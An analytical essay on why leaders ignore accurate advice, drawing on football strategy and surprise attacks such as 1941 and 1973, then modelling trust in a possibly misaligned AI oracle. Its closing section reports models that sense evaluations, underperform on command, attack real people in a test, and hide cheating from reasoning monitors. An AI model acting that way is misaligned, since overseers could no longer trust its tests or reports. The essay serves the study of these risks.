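Visible success seems to have mattered more than the research. Romer notes that two researchers found in 1978 that teams were too cautious on fourth down, and the first version of his own paper was online by 2002. But Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* dates the change in teams' behavior from 2017, when aggressive decisions helped Philadelphia win the Super Bowl. By then about 15 years had passed since Romer's first version and nearly 40 since the earlier study. Baseball corrected its salaries about 25 years after James's first writings, but only about five years after Oakland's success.

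One championship is very weak evidence. A team that gained 2.1 percentage points per game would need about 2,300 games, or more than 140 seasons, before its extra wins clearly stood out from luck. The results since then are no clearer. PFF's list of the five teams that went for it least between 2021 and 2025 includes the winners of three of the last four Super Bowls. Cleveland's decisions matched PFF's model 79% of the time, the third-highest rate in the league, but the team still "generally underwhelmed". If Philadelphia had lost in 2017, coaches might have resisted for several more years, although the case for going for it would have been just as good.

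Owners can also reduce the blame directly. In the sixth game of baseball's 2020 World Series, Tampa Bay's manager, Kevin Cash, removed the pitcher Blake Snell with a 1–0 lead. Snell had been pitching superbly, but batters tend to do better the third time they face the same pitcher in a game. Los Angeles soon took the lead and won the championship that night, and Cash's decision became notorious. However, the decision followed the club's usual approach, and the club kept him. An owner who is known to judge decisions by the odds at the time brings *k* down to 1 for the manager, even if fans still blame him.

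Staff turnover can change how a league plays even if no coach changes their mind. Romer reports that more than 20% of head coaches left their posts each year. If departures were spread evenly, about nine in ten posts would change hands within a decade. New coaches can bring a bolder approach from their previous team. Ben Johnson was an assistant to Detroit's Dan Campbell, one of the league's most aggressive coaches, before taking over in Chicago. By October 2026 Johnson was going for it on fourth down more often than Campbell, as Smith (2026) reports in *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more than Dan Campbell*.

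Making advice public may also have helped, by making it more embarrassing to ignore. Shulman expects trusted AI to have a similar effect in politics. In 2013 the New York Times began comparing coaches' decisions with those of a "4th-Down Bot". Coaches mostly disagreed with the bot then, but have since moved towards its choices. But Payton's case suggests that an unsuccessful gamble still attracts plenty of blame, even after years of such comparisons.

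### Were the coaches partly right?

Some of the coaches' resistance was reasonable, because the models' recommendations were less certain than they looked. Brill and colleagues resampled past games to create 101 alternative datasets, fitted a model to each and counted how many gave the same recommendation. They were confident in a recommendation only if at least 83% of the models gave it, which was true for just 48% of fourth downs from 2018 to 2022.

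In one game in 2023, a widely followed public model rated going for it a "strong" choice that added 3.6 percentage points to the team's chance of winning. Brill and colleagues estimated the gain at 1.1 points, and a field goal was the better choice in 44% of their models, so a coach who kicked there was not clearly refusing good advice.

The models also lack some information that coaches have. The public data round distances to whole yards, so a coach may see that the team needs two inches when the model's input is "one yard". Sandholtz and colleagues cite research showing that this rounding, and the fact that coaches choose when to go for it, made some models too aggressive.

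But these problems don't explain most of the early caution. Romer considered whether coaches knew things about their players or the weather that his averages missed. If coaches had gone for it only when they had good private reasons, their attempts should have turned out much better than the averages predicted. Romer checked 1,338 attempts and found almost no difference. Even where Brill and colleagues were confident, coaches chose correctly 91% of the time when they should have kicked and only 49% when they should have gone for it.

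The same check could help a government that had made enough decisions. If ministers claim to accept only the oracle's best recommendations, those they accept should turn out better, on average, than the oracle predicted.

### Competition between governments

Football had nearly ideal conditions for correcting a mistake of this kind. Its 32 teams face the same decision every week, and analysts can combine plays from thousands of games. Yet after two decades, coaches still rejected about half of the clearest recommendations to go for it on fourth down. Governments have few comparable decisions to learn from, and they rarely collapse. Leaders often lose office, but seldom because they rejected a concession that would have worked.

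The prime minister also has no owner who can promise protection. He or she could protect the ambassador by taking public responsibility for the concession. Getting the opposition to agree in advance could reduce the risk to the government, but it would mean telling more people about a secret plan.

International rivalry might speed the adoption of AI advice, as bidding for players sped the adoption of statistics in baseball. A government that followed its AI's advice could gain at the expense of those that refused, without having to convince them, and others would imitate a dramatic success. They would be copying a single result, though, as football teams did after Philadelphia's successful 2017 season. The advice Philadelphia followed happened to be sound, but a government that won a war on an AI's advice might only have been lucky.

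## Accurate warnings that leaders dismissed before surprise attacks

Long before AI, leaders had to decide whether to act on forecasts they could not check, such as intelligence warnings of an attack. A leader seldom meets the source, can't confirm the warning until the attack comes, and may have to do something expensive before then. Some of these warnings were right in every important detail, and historians have established who heard them and why those people did so little.

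Historians study these cases because the attacks happened, so the cases can't show how often leaders ignore accurate warnings. Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that warning successes may go unnoticed even inside the government, while nobody forgets a failure like Pearl Harbor. False warnings are also easy to forget, although leaders at the time had to deal with them.

### Stalin in 1941

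Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. By then, Stalin had received 87 separate, credible warnings, according to a count cited in *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of a book by the former CIA officer David Murphy. In April, an agent in Prague reported that the attack would come in the second half of June (Gateway to Russia, *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*). On 16 June, Soviet intelligence officers in Berlin reported that Hitler had made the final decision to attack on the 22nd. An official who handled that message recalls in *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (Espionage History Archive, 2015) that Stalin summoned him and his superior the next day.

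The historian Kirill Anderson says in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion* that about a week before the war, Stalin read a report that Germany would invade on 21 or 22 June and wrote on it, with some rude words, that the agent was a "disinformer".

Stalin dismissed the warnings mainly because he was certain that Hitler would not turn east until he had settled his war with Britain, a belief that German deception encouraged. Murphy reprints two letters, which may or may not be genuine, in which Hitler explained that German troops were in the east to escape British bombing and gave his word of honour that he would not attack. Stalin gave little weight to Churchill's warnings because he suspected Churchill of wanting to split the Soviet Union from Germany. He also feared that visible preparations, even in response to a false warning, would provoke an attack, and he let German aircraft fly reconnaissance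 missions deep into Soviet territory.

Honest reporting was dangerous too. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence until 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's opinions, and did well. A leader who could question a superhuman AI directly wouldn't depend on officials like Golikov, but most leaders would probably still get its advice through their staff.

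The warnings were less clear at the time than they look now. Greenspan, writing for the History website, reports that Soviet intelligence named the date exactly or almost exactly at least 47 times in the last ten days before the invasion, but adds that not every report was reliable. Anderson describes the information as very contradictory and says Stalin preferred the reports that predicted a later start to the war. Steury thinks Murphy is too quick to count some things as warnings, such as German troop movements in July 1940, but agrees with him that the intelligence services served Stalin well and that Stalin alone was to blame for ignoring them.

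Stalin was right that invading the Soviet Union was a terrible idea, so to predict the invasion, an analyst had to predict that Hitler would make a huge mistake. A year after the invasion, Hitler told the Finnish commander, Marshal Mannerheim, that he would once have called anyone crazy who said that a country could start a war with 35,000 tanks.

### Israel in 1973

Four-fifths of Israel's army in 1973 were reservists, so the country's defence depended on at least two days' notice of an attack. Military intelligence, the only service that produced estimates, had promised in writing that five or six days' notice was much more likely. When Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, the government had known for a few hours that an attack was coming. The war killed 2,656 Israelis, according to Brookings' *Enigma*.

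Military intelligence had relied on a doctrine that Israelis call "the concept". According to this doctrine, Egypt would not go to war until it had bombers that could reach Israeli airfields and Scud missiles that could threaten Tel Aviv, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The Egyptian half came from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser. Marwan had volunteered to spy for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and had handed over Egypt's actual war plans. Israeli leaders then stretched his information into a belief that the Arabs would not attack for years, because they would lose.

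But Marwan later reported that President Sadat had changed his mind and now thought anti-aircraft missiles would give his army enough cover to cross the Suez Canal and advance about five miles. In August the Soviet Union also delivered the Scuds. The analysts kept using Marwan's rule after he had told them it no longer held. An oracle's owners could easily do the same, by turning one of its answers into a policy and then defending that policy against its later answers.

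On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse to see Golda Meir, the prime minister. Accounts of the conversation differ, but in Brookings' version he cited "a very, very sensitive source" and said that the Syrian army was already in position to attack. When Meir asked whether Egypt would join in, he said, "I think they will cooperate," but gave no date.

Meir telephoned her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, around midnight. The next day Dayan discussed the warning with Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, and Zeira's deputy, Aryeh Shalev. They dismissed it as vague and probably guesswork, because they thought the Arabs were too weak to attack. Zusia Keniezer, the analyst responsible for Jordan, had listened to the meeting and concluded that war was coming on two fronts, but Shalev called him an alarmist.

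Five days later the CIA passed on more information from Hussein's source, including the number of Syrian divisions that were ready, and the Israelis told the Americans not to worry. The CIA did not press the point, because American officials assumed that Israel knew best. Their agreement with the Israeli estimate therefore added little independent support, though Israeli leaders may have taken it as confirmation.

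At a meeting on 3 October, Shalev told Meir that Egypt's build-up was an exercise and that the risk of war was low. Meir shook his hand and thanked him for calming her. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought that war was certain or highly likely. The generals and ministers who read their department's reports did not know this, because they saw only a single official estimate, in which war was still a "low probability".

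Early that morning Marwan called the Mossad with the code word for war. The Mossad's chief met him in London that evening and phoned home at 3:40 a.m. on the 6th to say the attack would start at 6 p.m., but it started at 2 p.m. Dayan opposed ordering a general mobilisation on Marwan's word, but Meir ordered a larger call-up than Dayan wanted.

The official inquiry blamed "persistent adherence" to the concept, The Wilson Quarterly (2014) reports, and Zeira and the chief of staff lost their jobs because of its conclusions. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that the inquiry was wrong to focus on an intelligence doctrine, and notes that one of its members had been exploring his chances of a cabinet post just before he joined.

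### The false alarm in spring

Marwan had used the code word before, in April 1973, when he told the Mossad that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Zeira and Shalev told the cabinet that an attack was very unlikely. The army called up some reserves anyway, and no attack came. According to Geller in *Israel Military Intelligence*, Sadat had also threatened war in 1971 and 1972 without starting one.

It is hard to say how much Israel spent on the spring alarm, partly because historians disagree about how it responded. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses records of government and general staff meetings to argue that nobody in charge thought war was imminent that spring, and that the reserves were called up for an Independence Day parade. It also rejects the common belief that Israel's measures deterred an attack.

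The greater harm was that the next warning became less credible. On 3 October, Shalev reminded Meir that his department had been right in May. But the evidence had changed since then. Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 in the spring, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two.

### Ukraine in 2022

American and British warnings of Russia's invasion of Ukraine were much more detailed and came months ahead. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, describe how officials briefed the White House in October 2021 on signs of a major attack. By December the Americans believed Russia had 70,000 troops near the border and could increase that to 175,000 for an offensive early in 2022.

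President Biden, the British government and the Baltic states took the warning that Russia would invade Ukraine seriously. In *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College, Jones (2026) observes that a warning helps only if it persuades the decision-maker to act, and cites Biden as an example of a leader who was persuaded. The US and Britain sent weapons and shared what they knew, and Biden released declassified intelligence to persuade sceptics abroad.

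Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was one of the sceptics. When Biden told him that Kyiv was the likely target, he reportedly replied that Russia would not invade. He thought the build-up was psychological pressure, and complained that the warnings were causing panic. That panic cost Ukraine's economy an estimated $15 billion or more. His commanders expected the main fighting in the east and thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion. When those troops attacked, they outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1.

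French military intelligence saw the same build-up but judged, in the words of France's top general, that conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service reportedly told the CIA's director that Russia would not invade, and he was in Ukraine when the invasion began. French and German officials also remembered that American claims about Iraq's weapons had been wrong.

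The Americans had made mistakes this time as well. Officials named 20 January as a likely date and Biden told allies that the attack could come on 16 February, but it came on the 24th. They were more seriously wrong about what would happen next. American analysts thought that Kyiv could easily fall, and a senior Ukrainian official recalls hearing that the country would last four or five days. The United States reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. If Zelensky had trusted the Americans about everything, he would have prepared better for the invasion but might also have fled when it came.

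### What a warning should do to an estimate

These leaders were wrong, but a good deal of doubt can be reasonable when somebody predicts a rare event. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 1%. A source detects 90% of attacks, and also gives a false alarm in 10% of the months without one. In 1,000 months there would be 10 attacks, 9 of them with a warning, and 990 quiet months with 99 false alarms. After a warning, the chance of an attack is therefore

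9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%.

A superhuman source might detect 99% of attacks and give a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet months. If attacks came in 100 of 10,000 months, it would give 99 correct warnings and about 10 false ones, so the chance of an attack after a warning would be about 91%.

Now suppose the leader thinks it equally likely that the source is of either kind. The answer is not halfway between 8% and 91%. On average, the two sources give warnings before 94.5% of attacks and in 5.05% of quiet months, so the chance of an attack is

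(0.01 × 0.945) / (0.01 × 0.945 + 0.99 × 0.0505) ≈ 16%.

The figure is so low because the poor source gives about ten times as many warnings as the good one. A warning should therefore lower the leader's confidence that the source is the good one from 50% to about 9%. The source may be superb, but the leader's estimate depends on what the leader believes about it. To be even 50% confident in the source after the warning, the leader would have to be 91% sure beforehand that it was the good one.

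Whether this doubt does harm depends on the response the leader is considering. A precaution that uses 1 unit of resources and would prevent the loss of 20 if an attack came is worth taking whenever the chance of attack is above 5%, so the doubtful leader at 16% and the trusting one at 91% should both take it. They should disagree about a more demanding response, such as a full mobilisation that makes sense only above 50%. The prime minister's concession is also demanding, since it needs a 75% chance of success.

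Israeli behaviour in 1973 fits this fairly well. Dayan thought war unlikely after Hussein's warning, but he visited the Golan Heights and sent some tanks, which Brookings credits with saving the front there. On 5 October the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes this as deliberate risk management. Neither man had to believe the warnings to take these precautions, but Israel most needed to call up its reserves, and that had to wait until someone believed them.

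Even minor precautions are hard to keep up. With the numbers above, a government that acted on every warning from the poor source would benefit overall, but it would respond to about ten false alarms for each real attack. Voters and soldiers would probably lose patience long before the first real attack. A precaution that deters an attacker also looks like a response to a false alarm.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an earlier stage of the same problem, when an analyst who has seen some signals must choose between alerting the leader now and waiting to learn more. An analyst who fears raising another false alarm will wait, so the leader gets a better-informed warning but has less time to act on it.

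### Noise, psychology and Handel's paradox

The oldest theory of these failures gives the most reason to think AI could help. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), Wohlstetter argued in 1962 that the United States missed the coming attack on Pearl Harbor because the signals were lost in noise. A machine that could read and remember every intercept ought to be very good at separating signals from noise. But noise does not explain why Golda Meir did so little after King Hussein of Jordan warned her in person, or why Stalin insulted an agent who had given him the right date.

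In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that major failures of warning are due mainly to leaders' psychology, not to analysts who miss the relevant data, so reorganising the intelligence services cannot prevent them. Israel's experience supports him. The inquiry into the 1973 war recommended that the Mossad build up its own analysts to challenge military intelligence. But in Lebanon in 1982, the Mossad placed too much trust in a Christian militia it was working with, and the head of military intelligence avoided a clash over it.

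Gat (2024) goes further in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, claiming that every attempt at strategic surprise in the 20th century succeeded. This may overstate how helpless defenders are, because historians can easily miss attacks that were called off when the attacker saw the other side mobilise.

Michael Handel, another scholar of intelligence, described a paradox that makes the boldest attacks the hardest to warn against: "The greater the risk, the less likely it seems". Because the victim doesn't expect such an attack, it is less risky for the attacker. Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7 and the Theory of Surprise* applies this paradox to the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people.

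Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of Hamas's plan at least a year before the October 2023 attack. In July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of it, and soldiers watching the border kept reporting rehearsals. Officers accepted that the plan and the training were real, but thought Hamas could not carry out the plan because they assumed the attackers would have to fight an alert Israeli army. Just before the attack, Israeli intelligence judged that Hamas could break through the border barrier in only a few places. Hamas broke through in about 30, against units at half strength because of a holiday. The officers had judged the military balance correctly, but this did not help because their army was not expecting a fight.

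*Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) adds that leaders can trust warning technology so much that they overlook a determined enemy with much simpler tools. It also discusses organisations that keep analysts from seeing the whole picture, but describes these explanations as incomplete without politics.

Handel's paradox implies that an oracle's most useful warnings would also sound the most like malfunctions, because they would predict attacks too reckless for human analysts to take seriously. The same reasoning misled people in all four cases. Stalin, the Israelis and the French each worked out what a sensible enemy would do. They were more or less right about how badly the attack would hurt the attacker or how the balance of forces stood, but they assumed the enemy would see it too.

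Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, is more hopeful. He compared failures with successes and found that warnings work when they are precise and leaders are willing to listen. American commanders had useful intelligence before both Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later, but they were receptive to it only before Midway. Gustafson and colleagues think Ukraine fits this pattern, at least in Washington and London.

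Dahl's second condition comes close to saying that leaders act on warnings when they are inclined to act on them. That condition would explain more if someone could measure a leader's receptiveness before the warning arrived. His first condition is also a problem, because precise warnings tend to come late. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 attack on Israel to argue that planning around an unambiguous warning is dangerous. Handel concluded in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977) that armies should plan on getting no warning at all.

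### What leaders could have checked

Leaders could check an enemy's capabilities far better than its intentions. In 1973, Israeli aircraft photographed the Syrian tanks, and by 2021 anyone could see Russia's build-up in commercial satellite images. But troops massed for an exercise look much like troops massed for a war, and the final order may go out only hours before the attack.

Some evidence did point to intentions. On 5 October 1973, the Soviet Union began flying the families of its diplomats and advisers out of Egypt and Syria, which made no sense if Egypt was only holding an exercise. Israel also had secret listening devices in Egypt that might have shown whether it planned to attack, but Zeira chose not to switch them on. According to The Forward's *In the Trenches, Panic and Disillusionment*, he said that they were on. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, analysts noticed it moving blood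 supplies towards the border.

An oracle could have helped even people who did not trust it by telling them where to look. Advice to switch on the listening devices, for example, would have been easy to follow without believing the forecast. But not every check would have worked. Israel later questioned 4,000 captured Egyptian soldiers, and only one had known on 3 October that war would start on the 6th. If Israel had captured and questioned a hundred Egyptians on 3 October, their answers would almost certainly have been reassuring.

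### Would a better source have helped?

Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, doubts that AI will end such surprises. In Brenner (2026), *Myth of the AI Oracle*, he argues that an AI often won't have the data it needs. In 1962 the United States flew no spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that there were no offensive missiles there, because the Soviet Union had never done such a thing before. An AI trained on the past might make the same mistake. This is a reason to expect errors from AI, but an adviser that makes errors is still superhuman if it makes fewer than people do.

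Brenner's more damaging argument is that AI cannot persuade someone who refuses to reconsider, and he gives Israel's intelligence chief in 1973 as an example. He also expects governments to have several AI systems that disagree, so a leader in Stalin's position could listen to the one that predicted a German invasion in 1942 rather than 1941.

Ashraf Marwan, the Mossad's Egyptian source, was probably the closest thing to an oracle that any of these governments had. His record was excellent apart from one false alarm, and his last call before the war moved Israel's leaders to act when a warning from King Hussein of Jordan and the massing of 850 Syrian tanks had not. Within hours the Mossad's chief was flying to meet him, and by the next morning Meir was calling up reserves. This suggests that leaders can come to trust one source more than all the others, and a superhuman AI with years of good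 forecasts might earn the same trust.

A superhuman AI would still have struggled to tell Meir what she needed to know in time. Marwan's warning was convincing partly because it gave a day and an hour. When Hussein warned her on 25 September, Egypt and Syria had probably not chosen either one. American officials likewise believed in December 2021 that Putin had not yet decided to invade. Before the attackers had decided, even a perfect adviser could have offered only a probability and a rough period, which Zeira would have called vague.

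## Discounting advice from an advisor that may have its own aims

Ashraf Marwan gave Israel excellent information, but its quality did not show whose side he was on. Eli Zeira, who ran Israel's military intelligence in 1973, later argued that Marwan was a double agent, and that Egypt had let him pass on years of true information so that Israel would believe him when it mattered. Historians still disagree about whether he was. An oracle's owners could have a similar worry, because a misaligned advisor, meaning an AI whose aims differ from those of the person it advises, may know just as much as a loyal one.

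The students and physicians who turned down good advice usually did worse as a result. But a prime minister who suspects the oracle is misaligned can be right to refuse its advice even when the advice is probably good.

### How much trust a recommendation needs

Suppose that following a recommendation gains *G* if the advisor is sound and loses *L* if it is not, both compared with refusing. If *p* is the probability that the advisor is sound, following has an expected value of

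*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is positive only if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 90, following the advice is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.9. A prime minister who is 85% sure that the oracle is loyal should therefore refuse, because following would lose 5 units on average. But if the oracle was loyal, the country misses out on 10 units, just as it would have if the prime minister had refused out of prejudice against machines.

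The right value of *p* can differ between questions, because a misaligned advisor may answer honestly when it has nothing to gain by lying. So *p* should be the chance that the particular recommendation is sincere. A prime minister might reasonably put it at 99% for advice on fishing quotas and 80% for advice on disarming.

The threshold also depends on what happens if leaders refuse the advice. A government about to lose a war may have 90 units to gain by following the oracle and only 10 to lose. It should then follow the oracle whenever *p* is above 0.1, even if it thinks the oracle is probably misaligned. A misaligned oracle would therefore have a reason to make its owners' situation look desperate.

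### Why a better oracle may need more trust

As sound oracles become more accurate, the prime minister needs less confidence that the oracle is sound, but only down to a limit. With the earlier payoffs for the concession, 1 unit gained or 3 lost, following a sound oracle that is right 90% of the time gains 0.6 units on average. If a misaligned oracle's concessions always fail, the prime minister needs to be 3/3.6 = 83% sure that the oracle is sound. That figure falls to 75% if a sound oracle is always right. It can't fall further, because the concession can't gain the country more than 1 unit.

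Greater ability also makes a misaligned oracle better at causing harm. Suppose it can find a concession that looks much like the others but loses the country 30 units, perhaps because the fishing grounds surround a naval base whose importance nobody has noticed. The threshold is then 30/31, or 97%, even though a sound oracle's advice would be perfect. A cleverer misaligned oracle can also wait for the question on which bad advice would do the most damage.

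The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*. If greater ability multiplies both by ten, the owners need as much trust as before. Greater ability lowers the threshold when it multiplies what a sound oracle can achieve by more than it multiplies what a misaligned one can destroy, which is plausible for medical research and much less so for war.

### What an advisor with other aims can communicate

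In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) modelled advice from an interested party. A sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The two want somewhat different things, and Crawford and Sobel found that the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

The standard example shows why. Suppose the share of the fishing rights that the country should give up is a number between 0 and 1, and the prime minister initially thinks every value is equally likely. The oracle knows the right share exactly but wants the country to give up 0.1 more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the share the country gives up and the share they prefer.

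If the prime minister believed whatever number the oracle gave, the oracle would add 0.1 to the truth. A prime minister who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the oracle would add 0.2, and so on, until the prime minister could learn nothing from an exact number. But the oracle can still credibly say whether the right number is below or above 0.3. The prime minister then concedes the average of that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the right number is exactly 0.3, the oracle would like 0.4, which is equally far from both concessions. It prefers the smaller concession when the right number is below 0.3 and the larger one when it is above, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

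This rough advice is still worth having. It cuts the prime minister's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, which is 63% of the reduction a fully honest oracle would achieve. If the oracle wanted only 0.01 more than the country should give, it could distinguish seven ranges and achieve 96% of that reduction. If it wanted at least 0.25 more, it could communicate nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that communication is generally more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

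The oracle in this example already knows the right answer, so making it more intelligent would not help the prime minister. Only the difference between its aims and the country's limits its usefulness.

A real prime minister would be worse off in one respect than the receiver in the model, who knows exactly how the sender's aims differ. Ministers can often correct for a human advisor's bias. An admiral probably wants more ships, for example, so ministers can assume the navy needs somewhat fewer than the admiral recommends. But nobody knows what a misaligned oracle would want, or in which direction to correct its advice.

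The model also assumes that the receiver cannot check anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which the advisor can withhold information but cannot lie, because the information is verifiable. The receiver can then treat silence as a bad sign, much as a car buyer might if the seller won't show the inspection report. An AI's motives matter much less when its advice can be verified. For example, the attack on HAWK would have broken the scheme just as well if a hostile AI had found it.

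### Honest until it matters

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel studied advisors who speak more than once. The listener does not know whether the advisor is a friend or an enemy, and some decisions matter more than others. An enemy that is caught lying loses all future influence, so it may tell the truth while little is at stake and lie once a decision is important enough to justify losing that influence.

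A good record is weak evidence that an advisor has no aims of its own. Suppose the prime minister initially thinks there is a 70% chance that the oracle is sound, a 20% chance that it is loyal but incompetent, and a 10% chance that it is misaligned and patient. An incompetent oracle would be right half the time and, for simplicity, the other two would always be right on minor matters.

| | Before | After 10 successes | After 1,000 successes |
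|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Loyal but incompetent | 20% | 0.02% | almost 0% |
| Misaligned and patient | 10% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Ten successes almost rule out incompetence, but they make misalignment slightly more likely. Further successes change nothing. If the threshold is 90%, no number of successes on minor matters is enough to meet it. The rule of three gives an upper bound on an oracle's failure rate only for decisions where it would behave as it did in its track record.

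A record is more informative if it includes occasions when a misaligned oracle would have been tempted to betray the country. Suppose the country faces a medium-sized crisis in which a patient, misaligned oracle would have had an even chance of betraying it, and the oracle's advice turns out to be good. The probability that the oracle is sound then rises from 87.5% to 93%. The prime minister learns more about the oracle from one such crisis than from a thousand decisions about office equipment, but the country has to risk a betrayal to get that evidence.

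A hostile AI advisor that is waiting for the right moment to mislead its owners is also useful to them until that moment comes. If they never consult it on a decision important enough to be worth losing their trust over, it might keep giving them good advice indefinitely.

### Two games of chess with liars

Zane's *Deception Chess* (2023), a post on LessWrong, reports a small experiment on whether people can use advice when some of their advisors are lying. A weak player called Alex played against a chess computer somewhat better than he was. Three stronger players advised him. He knew that one was honest and that two were trying to make him lose, but he didn't know which one was honest.

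Alex won, but afterwards he put a 70% probability on aphyer, one of the deceivers, being the honest advisor. He had also turned down a sacrifice that Zane, the actual honest advisor, thought would lead to an easily won endgame. Everyone found the sacrifice suspicious. Zane later wondered whether it would have been better not to suggest moves that looked like tricks, even when they were good. A loyal oracle that adopted this policy would withhold the surprising recommendations that, according to premise 1, make up much of its value.

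Aphyer had roughly followed the strategy in Sobel's model, giving Alex almost entirely honest advice to build trust for a later betrayal. The computer played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. Aphyer thought 15 more moves would quite likely have been enough.

At one point aphyer tried to steer Alex away from a strong-looking queen move by inventing a worry that the opponent might trap the queen. Alex took the advice. A chess engine later showed that the worry was correct, so by believing the lie Alex avoided a possible blunder that the honest advisor supported. Alex concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisors, and avoided positions that looked risky. He found it much easier to judge suggested moves than to find his own, which fits Christiano's view that checking is easier than finding.

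In the second game, a beginner lost despite having three advisors who were all far better than he was. His decisive mistake was capturing a rook on a deceiver's advice, and he lost his queen as a result. The honest advisor had insisted that the capture was a horrible blunder, but time was short. The player said afterwards that he had been sure this deceiver was lying.

So the first player won without knowing whom to trust, and the second lost although he had identified one of the liars. The organiser never arranged a third game, and two are too few to show how often either thing happens, especially since the players, advisors and opponents were all different and the beginner was confused about chess notation. A superhuman liar would presumably make fewer mistakes than aphyer did, but a government would have more than three hours to assess the advice.

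### When honesty loses the client

*Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) reports seven studies in which 802 participants bet on whether a lottery would come up black or white. In each of 20 rounds, participants hired one of two advisors to choose the bet and also saw what the other recommended. Both advisors had the same evidence. The honest advisor always reported it truthfully. The strategic advisor also did so when hired, but when it was not hired and the evidence was weak, it confidently recommended the opposite colour to the one the evidence favoured.

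This works because an advisor with no influence has little to lose. Suppose the evidence favours black by 55% to 45%. The honest advisor recommends black and the ignored one recommends white. White wins in 45% of such rounds, and the ignored advisor then seems to have known something the other did not. In the other 55% it is wrong, but it was already being ignored.

Participants hired the strategic advisor more often as the rounds went on, although its recommendations were never more likely to be right. The effect was largest when the evidence was weakest. Groups that voted and pairs who discussed the choice also came to favour the strategic advisor. In one of the seven studies, the effect was not statistically significant.

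These clients did not lose much, because the strategic advisor told the truth once they had hired it. The danger is what an advisor might do later with influence won this way. Evidence in foreign policy is often weak, so a government with two AI advisors might come to favour whichever had contradicted the other just before something went wrong. But Kurvers and colleagues programmed their advisor to compete for clients, and an AI would behave like this only if its training or aims gave it a similar motive.

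### What researchers know about current models

There is little evidence that any current model gives good advice in order to betray its users later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that models could deliberately underperform when told to. But AISI had not found them trying to do so unprompted, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS.

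Researchers have since found more reasons to doubt that tests would reveal such a strategy. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports AISI's latest findings in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. A model that can tell tests from real use could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, and its test results would then be like an oracle's record on office equipment.

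A model can notice that it is being tested without cheating on the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's awareness of a possible test shaped a real choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. However, cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so it is hard to know how much to discount the results.

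Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to learn an oracle's intentions by asking. If an oracle mistook the prime minister's dispute for an exercise, it might recommend something it would never recommend to a real government.

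Reading a model's reasoning helps only if it includes the considerations that led to the model's answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found that a model they penalised for writing about its plans to cheat could learn to hide those plans and keep cheating. If a government penalised its AI advisor for alarming explanations, it might likewise get more reassuring explanations for the same advice. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has since found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn they are being monitored.

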